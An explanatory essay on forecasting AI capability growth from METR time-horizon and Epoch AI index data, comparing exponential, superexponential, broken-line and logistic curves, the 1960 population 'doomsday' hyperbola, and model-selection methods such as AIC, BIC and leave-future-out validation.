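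This argument has a gap, because an AI system can outperform people without reaching the 50% success rate that defines the horizon. Suppose that people who attempt a certain type of ten-year project succeed one time in ten. An AI system that succeeds one time in five is better than they are, but its 50% horizon is still shorter than ten years. Since METR ignores failed human attempts, the human success rate is not part of the definition. The argument works only if AI systems will succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, or if forecasters redefine the horizon as a comparison with people.

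Sourbut's chain of subtasks shows why the stronger condition is hard to meet. If each step has any fixed chance of a fatal error, a long enough chain brings the success rate below one half. The horizon can become very long as that chance falls, but it is infinite only when the chance is zero. People complete long projects by noticing and correcting their mistakes, and AI systems could do the same. Error correction would lengthen the horizon, but it would make it infinite only if the chance of an uncorrectable error also kept falling as the project went on.

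The choice of curve depends heavily on why long tasks are hard. Checking the references in an encyclopedia takes a long time because there are many of them, while proving a difficult theorem takes a long time because the right idea is hard to find. If AI systems fail mainly through occasional slips, their horizons should grow as slips become rarer, which is compatible with a plain exponential. If they fail mainly because the right ideas are too hard to find, a sufficiently capable system might become able to do tasks of many lengths at once. METR's longer tasks tend to have both more steps and harder ones, so its results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

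People also disagree about what very long horizons mean. A task of 250,000 hours would take one person 125 working years, so no evaluator could time someone doing it. Much shorter horizons are also hard to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. The METR author asks whether a three-year horizon would mean completing a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

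Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the trend could stay exponential for a decade before turning upwards. The same author points out that there is little data on how superexponential growth will be, although different assumptions about it move the arrival of the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the argument depends on how one interprets horizon lengths, and lets users of its model choose exponential or slower growth instead. The infinite-horizon argument is a reason to give superexponential curves some weight, but not a reason to prefer r = 0.9, with an end date 40 months away, to r = 0.97, with one 11 years away.

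Another argument for superexponential growth is that AI systems speed up the research that improves them. This feedback would give r a cause and, in principle, a value that researchers could measure. The end date would still not be a literal prediction, because one month before the r = 0.9 curve ends, the horizon is doubling every three days, faster than developers can train, test and release new systems. Li and colleagues show that in a simple feedback model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use removes the date at which growth becomes infinite. Growth can still be extremely fast, so the delay is not a reason to return to an exponential curve.

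### When inputs run out

The argument for a logistic curve is that AI progress uses up resources that developers cannot keep multiplying. Sourbut thinks they are probably running out of raw examples on the internet for some kinds of activity. In mathematics and coding, they can instead use practice problems that a computer checks, but this takes computing power. He estimates that this computing power is now growing perhaps tenfold a year. He expects growth to slow to about fourfold a year, possibly before the end of 2026, and later to about 1.5-fold, once developers have bought most of the available supply and depend on better hardware.

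These figures allow an estimate of the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon rises as a fixed power of compute and doubles every 4 months while compute grows tenfold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would double every 6.6 months, and if it grew 1.5-fold, every 23 months. The assumption of a fixed power is crude, since some of today's progress comes from better methods rather than more compute. Under this assumption, the curve would bend each time compute growth slowed, but the horizon would keep doubling. Sourbut also expects progress to slow but not halt.

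Scarce inputs therefore support straight pieces with a break between them more than they support a logistic. A logistic needs a cause that brings growth to zero at some level, such as a task length beyond which more data and computing no longer help. Sourbut's account contains no such level. Developers may also find a new input when an old one runs short, as they did when they turned to reinforcement learning after years of relying mainly on text from the internet. Several successive S-shaped curves can add up to something close to an exponential, so if one method slows, that is weak evidence that the whole trend will level off.

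One weakness of a curve made of straight pieces is that a forecaster can nearly always find a plausible cause for a break after seeing it. Epoch AI uses two versions of this curve. In one, software looks for the date at which a break best fits the data. In the other, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, have a separate line from earlier models. The second version is easier to defend because it ties the break to a known change in the technology. However, anyone who extends the latest line to a threshold assumes that no comparable change will happen first, and the data behind that line cannot support this assumption.

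### The hyperbola that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a hyperbola for world population in the journal *Science*. Their formula was

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The population becomes infinite when the year reaches 2026.87, and the paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Because the power of 0.99 is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on this curve, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and would double every 5 years by 2016.

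The authors also proposed a mechanism for their formula. Animals in a limited space compete with one another, so their numbers grow more slowly as the space fills up, and a logistic curve describes fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well. The authors suggested that people, because they can communicate and cooperate, might become better at producing food and overcoming dangers as their population grows, which would make the growth rate rise with the population. Some forecasters expect the same kind of feedback when AI systems do AI research.

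The evidence looked strong. The authors used 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years, and their formula was typically off by about 7%. The estimated end date also seemed to become more certain as data accumulated. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own error as 5.5 years either way.

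*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also points to the 5.5-year margin. That margin covers only parameter uncertainty, not the possibility that the population would stop following a hyperbola, which is what happened.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, just as the paper appeared. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula nevertheless stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. A population total changes slowly, so it can stay close to a curve for decades after its growth rate no longer matches. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, while actual growth was below 2%. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. By the end of 2025 it has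 the population doubling every six months.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, because the paper's forecast applied only if growth continued as before. Von Foerster and his coauthors even called for some way of holding families to just over two children, which they said would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, but they had assumed this would take an extraordinary effort and treated continued acceleration as the normal course of events.

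With newer data, the old curve still fits just as well over the period when its mechanism held. The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found a hyperbolic period that began around 1700 and, when extrapolated, reaches infinity in 2030. A forecaster who judged the hyperbola only by its fit to past centuries could still accept that prediction.

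Birth rates and the growth rate would have given warning roughly 30 years earlier than the population total. For a superexponential forecast of AI, the corresponding evidence is how much AI systems actually speed up AI research. That speedup could shrink for some time while the time horizon stayed close to its predicted curve.

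## Comparing the curves on past data

Forecasters usually choose among growth curves by checking which best matches past measurements. They can score the match in several ways, such as by measuring a curve's error on the points used to fit it or on later results that are already known. These scores can rule out some bad curves, but they can't test how well a curve predicts results after the latest measurement, which is the period being forecast.

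### Error on the fitted points

Least squares is the standard way to fit a curve. For each AI system, the forecaster squares the gap between the curve and the measured value. The best-fitting curve has the smallest sum of these squares.

That sum is useful for setting the parameters of one curve, but not for choosing between a simple curve and a more flexible version of it, because adding a parameter never increases the sum. A straight line is a parabola with no bend, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

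A close fit also does not show that the simple curve is right. Suppose that growth follows a parabola on the logarithmic scale, and that the doubling time shrinks from 5.1 to 3.3 months over two and a half years. A straight line on that scale can stay within 15% of the true horizon for the whole period. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a fit accounts for, would be above 0.99. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its original exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) object in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR compared that curve with too few alternatives.

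Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a charge for each extra parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. A lower AIC or BIC is better. With 15 AI systems and normally distributed errors, a parabola needs to cut the line's squared error by more than 12% to get the lower AIC, and by more than 17% to get the lower BIC. *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025), which covers biological growth curves, gives a corrected AIC for small samples. It adds 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1) to the AIC, so the parabola needs to cut the error by more than 22%. If the parabola cuts the error by 15%, it has the lower plain AIC, but the line has the lower BIC and corrected AIC.

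The criteria disagree because AIC is designed to select the model closest to the process that produced the data, and BIC the model that is most probable given the data. More data does not always resolve the disagreement. In *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026), AIC and BIC select different models for a series that runs from 1859 to 2012.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the corrected AIC to METR's data and converts the scores into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 across the curves compared. For the 50% time horizon, the exponential gets a weight of 0.55 and a hyperbola 0.45. The author also defines a different horizon, the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. For that horizon, the exponential gets 0.01 and the hyperbola 0.99.

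The author warns that these results, including the 0.99, depend heavily on which systems the analysis includes, and it leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The measure is also unstable. It gives 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested after most of the analysis was complete. The figure for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes if people with better incentives would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% implied by METR's data.

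Both criteria also count each data point as separate evidence unless the model accounts for how the points are related. In *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), a combination of three S-shaped curves beats a power law on daily prices by 2,547 AIC points, an enormous margin. The paper still concludes that AIC alone can't be used to identify the kind of process that produced the prices, because each day's price is so close to the previous day's. METR's repeated attempts are also correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all passes or all failures. The real share is 83%, so an eighth attempt adds much less information than the first.

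### Leaving out one point or the whole future

Cross-validation scores a curve on data left out of the fit. In the leave-one-out version, the forecaster removes one point, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. A curve that bends to pass through individual points does badly on this test.

However, the test is too easy for data in time order. The forecaster has to predict GPT-4's time horizon with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o already on the chart. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that testing this way makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, because later observations help predict earlier ones. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes this as a test of interpolation.

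Fitting the curve to all the data up to a cutoff date and scoring it on held-out later data is closer to what a forecaster does. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* (2021) holds back the last several years of mortality data. Bürkner and colleagues describe a version with a moving cutoff, which starts once there are enough observations to fit the model and then advances through the series. This produces several tests from one series, but they overlap, and the earliest fits use few points.

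### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study applied a moving-cutoff test to four measures of AI progress:

- the ECI, with data from March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1
- a maths index that Epoch built from several benchmarks
- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

On each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, with t in years and y standing for the index score or the logarithm of the horizon.

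| Curve | Formula for y | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | None |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | None |
| Line with an optional break | The slope can change once, if this lowers the BIC | None |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | p > 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | c > 0 |
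| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | t₀ > 0 |

Epoch fitted all eight curves to the data before a cutoff date, predicted the later scores, then added one observation to the training data and repeated the process. The first cutoff ranged from January 2024 for METR's horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. Epoch then calculated the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use the six-month window as its main test.

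Epoch also prepared each data set in four ways. One included only systems that set a new record on release, and another included only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing straight lines between records. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

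To check how easily the rankings changed, Epoch removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and ranked the curves again. It also counted a curve among the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations, a curve meets that threshold if it beats the winner after just one of the deletions. Epoch describes the check as approximate and does not present it as a formal statistical test.

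The reasoning split did best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A later analysis by Epoch AI estimates that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

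WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on coding with so few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The other three measures consist mainly of maths and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

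The study gives good evidence that progress on these three measures was faster after 2024 than a single line from 2023 onwards would imply. It gives much less evidence about what comes next, partly because none of the eight curves levels off, so a plateau could not have been the best fit. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Nobody fitting a line to ECI scores in June 2024 would have had a separate line for reasoning models, since OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Later knowledge can influence which curves the analyst tries even when later scores are held back from the fitting.

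### Four trajectories with nearly the same score

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed the individual task results. METR calculates a horizon for each system and fits a line through the horizons. Moss instead used a Bayesian model to estimate the systems' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend in ability together. Such a model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown, and updates it with the data to get a posterior.

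Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability: a line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. A line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The data covered version 1.1 of METR's tests up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The leave-one-out scores, which are sums of logarithms of the probabilities given to the omitted results, differed by at most about 6 points across the four shapes. The forecast dates for a 50% horizon differed much more:

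| Trend in ability | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
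| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, the mean dates for the line and the quadratic are 31 months apart. The line's 95% interval is only 28 months wide, so someone who reported only the linear forecast would give an interval that excludes the quadratic's mean, even though the two curves have practically the same score.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost identical to the prior, so the date would have come from Moss's assumptions rather than METR's measurements. This doesn't show that growth will stay finite.

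Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected some of the curves to fit that longer record badly, and guessed that a line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then combined versions 1.0 and 1.1 and fitted the curves again. The scores were even closer together, within about 3 points, but the older systems added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss prefers the shorter data set because the kink falls roughly where version 1.1 begins. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it leaves out the period that the curves fit worst.

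Korenblit, a data science student who followed up the analysis, fitted a line with one break and put the break in early 2024. The best-predicting combination of the two curves put 64% of the weight on the broken line, but the two fitted almost equally well. Korenblit calls the result "a lean, not a clear win".

The replies also discussed the 80% horizon, which Moss thought METR had overstated roughly tenfold. Tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty at some length, a 99% chance on the easier half of the tasks and a 17% chance on the harder half. Its success rate on a random task of that length is only 58%. Moss calls the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty the "typical" horizon, and the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task the "marginal"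 horizon. The marginal horizon matters in practice, but Moss believed METR reported something close to the typical one.

Kwa disagreed with Moss's claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, because METR fits its success curve to all attempts at all tasks, easy and hard, which brings its result closer to the marginal horizon. For what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss withdrew the claim, but was not convinced that METR calculates the marginal horizon either.

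Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal definition was right, but his own Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's gave much shorter ones. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. About 25 of the 30 longest tasks have only an estimated human time. In a note for METR (March 2026), Barry suggested that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and said any increase from zero to 50% was hard to rule out.

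The dispute changes the forecast less than a tenfold disagreement might suggest. Moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays Moss's date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 months on the quadratic, 12 on the power law and 20 on the line. Moss summarises the effect as no more than about a year, but that is true only of the accelerating curves. The 20-month delay on the line is almost two-thirds as long as the gap between the line's and the quadratic's dates at 50% success.

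### Why a six-month test cannot settle a five-year forecast

Curves that are almost the same after six months can differ enormously after five years. In the earlier example of a slightly accelerating parabola, the straight line stayed within 15% of the parabola during the two and a half years of data. Six months after the data ends, the parabola is 1.5 times as high as the line, which is still less than METR's usual factor-of-two error for a single system. Five years after the data ends, it is about 900 times as high. The parabola reaches the line's five-year level in only 3.3 years.

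Even extreme curves can be consistent with past data. The plain hyperbola that becomes infinite in month 8 reaches only 48 hours after 6 months, while the exponential with the same first doubling time reaches 34 hours. With normal measurement error, a measurement of one new system would not reliably distinguish them.

Repeating the test at several cutoffs provides less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because the test periods overlap. Only four separate six-month periods fit between the first cutoff for METR's horizon, in January 2024, and the publication of Epoch's study, and only two fit for WeirdML. Those periods also covered the same wave of progress, driven by reasoning models, so a curve could predict all of them well and still be wrong about later changes.

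Nobody can yet run a proper five-year test on this data. To score five-year forecasts in late 2026, an analyst would have to fit the curves to systems released by late 2021. Only two of the 15 record-setting systems that Ge and colleagues took from METR, GPT-2 and davinci-002, had been released by then. A line fits any two points perfectly, so the analyst couldn't estimate its error, and a parabola needs at least three points.

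More data from one period would not fully solve the problem either, because the same process can follow different curves at different times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a case in which human researchers first produce exponential growth. AI systems then do more of the research and shorten each round of improvement, so growth becomes superexponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally levels off as capability nears a limit. A six-month test during the second phase would favour a superexponential curve, which would be right for that phase but wrong for the long run.

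A short test can still show that a trend held up for a while, or that a curve failed almost immediately. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, fits METR's trend to systems released before a chosen date and compares the predictions with systems released later, but says the check "cannot validate the future path".

### How an analyst can reach a preferred curve

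Analysts make many choices before they compare curves, and each may be defensible. Epoch's study prepared the data in four ways, two of which allowed two ways of averaging the errors, and tested five forecasting distances. That makes 30 possible rankings of the curves for each measure. Epoch picked its main distance in advance and checked the alternatives. An analyst who looked at all 30 rankings and published only one could probably find support for any of several curves.

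An analyst can remove early systems from the data set because they use a different technology, or keep them because a longer record is better. The values of the remaining points are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible difficulty curve moved the horizons of some early systems outside METR's 95% intervals, and shifts in these early points can easily create or remove a bend in the trend.

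An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's horizon in October 2024. In *General capability*, Lewis argues that a shared measurement problem could explain both speedups, since people design benchmarks in response to the AI systems available at the time. If so, an analyst who cites both as support is counting the same evidence twice.

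The forecast also depends on which years of data are used to fit the curve. *METR Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of three months using only 2025 data and four months using data from 2024 and 2025. A time horizon of 12 hours would grow to a working year in 22 months at the first rate and 30 months at the second. An analyst could justify the shorter timeline by saying that recent data are the most relevant, or the longer one by saying that a single year is too noisy. Both arguments are sound, so the analyst should choose which years to use before seeing the dates they produce.

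An analyst who scores errors in hours judges curves almost entirely on the latest systems, which have the longest horizons. Suppose a curve predicts 5 hours for a system with a 4-hour horizon, and 6 minutes for one with a 3-minute horizon. Measured in hours, the first squared error is 400 times the second. On a logarithmic scale, the second is about ten times the first, because the curve is wrong by a factor of 2 for the second system and 1.25 for the first.

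Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve by minimising squared error on the horizons themselves, and argue from it that progress has already passed its inflection point. They report a mean squared error of 27 for that curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so its fit minimised a different error from the one reported. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they calculated the errors on the data used for fitting. The fitting method has a large effect on these errors. Ge and colleagues' own exponential model has extra parameters and can match METR's curve almost exactly, yet its error is 2,875, more than eight times as high, a difference that the shape of the curve cannot explain.

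### What to fix in advance

The best protection is to write down the choices in a plan before looking at any forecast dates. The plan should name the measure and its version, the rule for including systems, the first date in the window, the scale and the error measure. It should list every curve, including at least one that slows down and one that speeds up, and state how close to the best score a curve must come for the forecaster to keep it. If a change becomes necessary, for example because METR replaces its tasks, the forecaster can publish the results with and without the change.

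The plan also needs a rule for near-ties, because they are the usual outcome. If only the curve with the lowest error is kept, a tiny difference in fit shifts the forecast by years. It is better to report the date from every curve that passes and decide separately how much weight each one gets.

Anyone designing a new study already knows how the last few years went, so the fairest test is on systems that do not exist yet. A forecaster can publish each curve's predictions now and say when they should differ by more than the measurement error. Starting from a 12-hour time horizon, an exponential with a four-month doubling time predicts 96 hours after one year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the prediction is 125 hours, which is too close to 96 to tell the curves apart. After two years the predictions are 768 hours and about 5,000. That gap would be large enough to decide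 between the two curves, if somebody has found a way to measure horizons that long.

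## Deciding whether the trend has bent

A forecaster who extends only the latest growth rate assumes that older data no longer apply. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) fitted an exponential to its time horizons three times, with data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. For each fit's doubling time, the table below gives the growth per year and the date when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours). Each forecast starts from the newest system in METR's table, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

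| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are nearly 18 months apart, although all three curves are exponentials and they share most of their recent data.

### How far back to start

The argument for favouring recent data is that it is more relevant to current systems. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent page, and its horizon of a few seconds is weak evidence about systems that developers now train to reason and use tools. If the growth rate has changed, the older points pull the estimate towards the old rate.

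The case for using all the data is that a long series is less sensitive to noise. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 320, which is six doublings in 18 months, or one every 93 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, there would be only five doublings, and the doubling time would be 112 days, or 20% longer. Over the whole series since GPT-2, the same error removes one doubling out of nearly 13 and lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. An error of almost this size is possible, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to 12.

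METR gives a doubling time of 107 to 161 days for the data since 2023. That range alone puts the working month anywhere from May 2027 to February 2028. The table has no range for the data since 2024, which cover fewer systems.

The new tasks in version 1.1 account for part of the apparent speedup. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Growth since 2024 was much faster than the long-run average on both versions, so the bend appears even without the new tasks.

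The bend is also recent. In its original paper, METR found that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%, so a forecaster in March 2025 could have started the trend line in 2019 or 2023 and forecast nearly the same date.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that went wrong because of this choice. In mid-January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and she added a few hours in case growth had become faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the doubling time since 2023 would have given 45 hours for the end of 2026, and using the doubling time since 2024 would have given about 120, so even with her upward adjustment, her forecast was far below the recent trend.

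Newer data have not settled which window is best. Poleg's site *Old/New*, which charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Both are almost the same as in January.

### The break in 2024

The ECI also shows a change of pace. If growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, to Epoch AI's later figure of 14 points a year, it was previously a little over 7 points a year. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of about 8 months before April 2024 and 4.3 months afterward. The later doubling time matches METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023 but is much longer than its estimate of 89 days since 2024.

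A computer search for the best break will always find one, even in random scatter around a straight line. A break found this way should therefore be accepted only if it reduces the error by more than we would require for a date chosen beforehand. The release of o1-preview in September 2024 is an independent date, but it came five months after the estimated break. In Epoch AI's table, the best score among models without reasoning also rose, from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or 9.5 points a year. This hints that the speedup began before reasoning models, but only weakly, because both scores have error ranges of several points.

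Since the break, the public record has stayed fairly close to a straight line. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's in-house version of the ECI, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% above Epoch's 14 points a year, a small difference compared with the change in 2024, and the two versions of the index may not match exactly. Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon alarmed many people in May 2026, was not far off the ECI trend.

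Mythos Preview could also be a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged growth rate, though he was always sceptical of this reading. A step is easy to mistake for faster growth. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and also jumps by 5 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 21.5 points a year, about one and a half times the true rate. A forecaster who extends that line assumes a similar jump will happen every year.

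Even a real acceleration may not last if it came from scaling up new methods from a very low level. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, thinks the timing supports this explanation because the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much.

### The claim that growth is already levelling off

Ge and colleagues use METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. Their logistic curve has its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per day, on 6 June 2025. The title of their February 2026 preprint is a question, but the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

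On a logistic curve, the growth rate at horizon h is

growth rate = g × (1 − h ÷ K)

where g is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. At the inflection point, h is half of K, so growth has fallen to half its initial rate. If the curve were right, doublings in June 2025 would have been taking twice as long as in the early years. METR's windows show doublings getting faster over that period.

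The logistic curve can still fit well because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, which is 4% of GPT-5's 138-minute horizon on the old tasks but almost all of GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon. A logistic curve that bends in June 2025 and matches the 2025 systems gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute, which is too short by a factor of more than five but is an error of only about 5 minutes.

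The estimated location of the bend therefore depends mostly on the five systems from 2025, whose horizons are uncertain. The newest, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes, with a range of 81 to 411. A horizon at the top of that range would suggest accelerating growth instead of a plateau.

Ge and colleagues call their fit in-sample because they had so few systems that they held none back for testing. They also say they aimed to estimate the inflection point, not to produce accurate forecasts.

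Their other model tries to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and reasoning ability comes mainly from later training. Each follows its own S-shaped curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. If base ability levels off at the equivalent of 20 minutes and reasoning can multiply it by ten, the horizon levels off at 200 minutes. A third technology that multiplied the horizon by another ten would raise that limit to 2,000 minutes.

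The model puts the inflection points for base ability and reasoning in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-shaped curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. Growth can never speed up in that simplified version, but it can in the fitted model because reasoning starts from zero and adds to base ability.

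OpenAI has since published data relevant to this split, showing how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The flat period supports the idea that reasoning and other later training drove progress in those years. The improvement since then counts against the idea that base ability has levelled off for good. However, the data come from only one company, which acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

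### Comparing the predictions with later systems

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling on its inflection date, which for this curve is early June 2025. METR's horizons on the old tasks were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the curve passes through about 100 minutes in early June. Its ceiling is therefore roughly 200 minutes or slightly more. The next table compares this curve with the three exponentials, all in hours.

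| | February 2026 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
| Measured horizon | 12 | 16 or more | About 40 |
| Exponential, data since 2024 | 9 | 15 | 49 |
| Exponential, data since 2023 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Exponential, data since 2019 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Logistic, inflection in June 2025 | Under 4 | Under 4 | Under 4 |

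The figure for Astra is second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of METR's November update, which puts the newest systems' horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, counting from September 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027.

Opus 4.6 is enough to reject the logistic curve with this ceiling, because the range for its horizon, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the curve. The change of tasks does not explain the gap. If version 1.1 had inflated the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 55%, as much as it raised GPT-5's, the horizon on the old tasks would still be nearly 8 hours.

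The projections from the base-and-reasoning model and METR's long-run exponential were also too low. Ge and colleagues report that the model's projections stay close to the exponential until about July 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the exponential gives a horizon of just over 6 hours by then, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in April.

These results do not rule out a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. They also do not refute the argument that growth depends on new breakthroughs, since developers may have found some in the meantime. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. The long-run exponential did turn out to be wrong, but because progress was faster than it predicted, not slower as they had proposed.

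The readings also can't establish that growth since 2024 follows one particular exponential. The February predictions from all three exponentials fell within the range for Opus 4.6. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous months could be real or a statistical artefact. The reading for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, and the November update used a new set of tasks.

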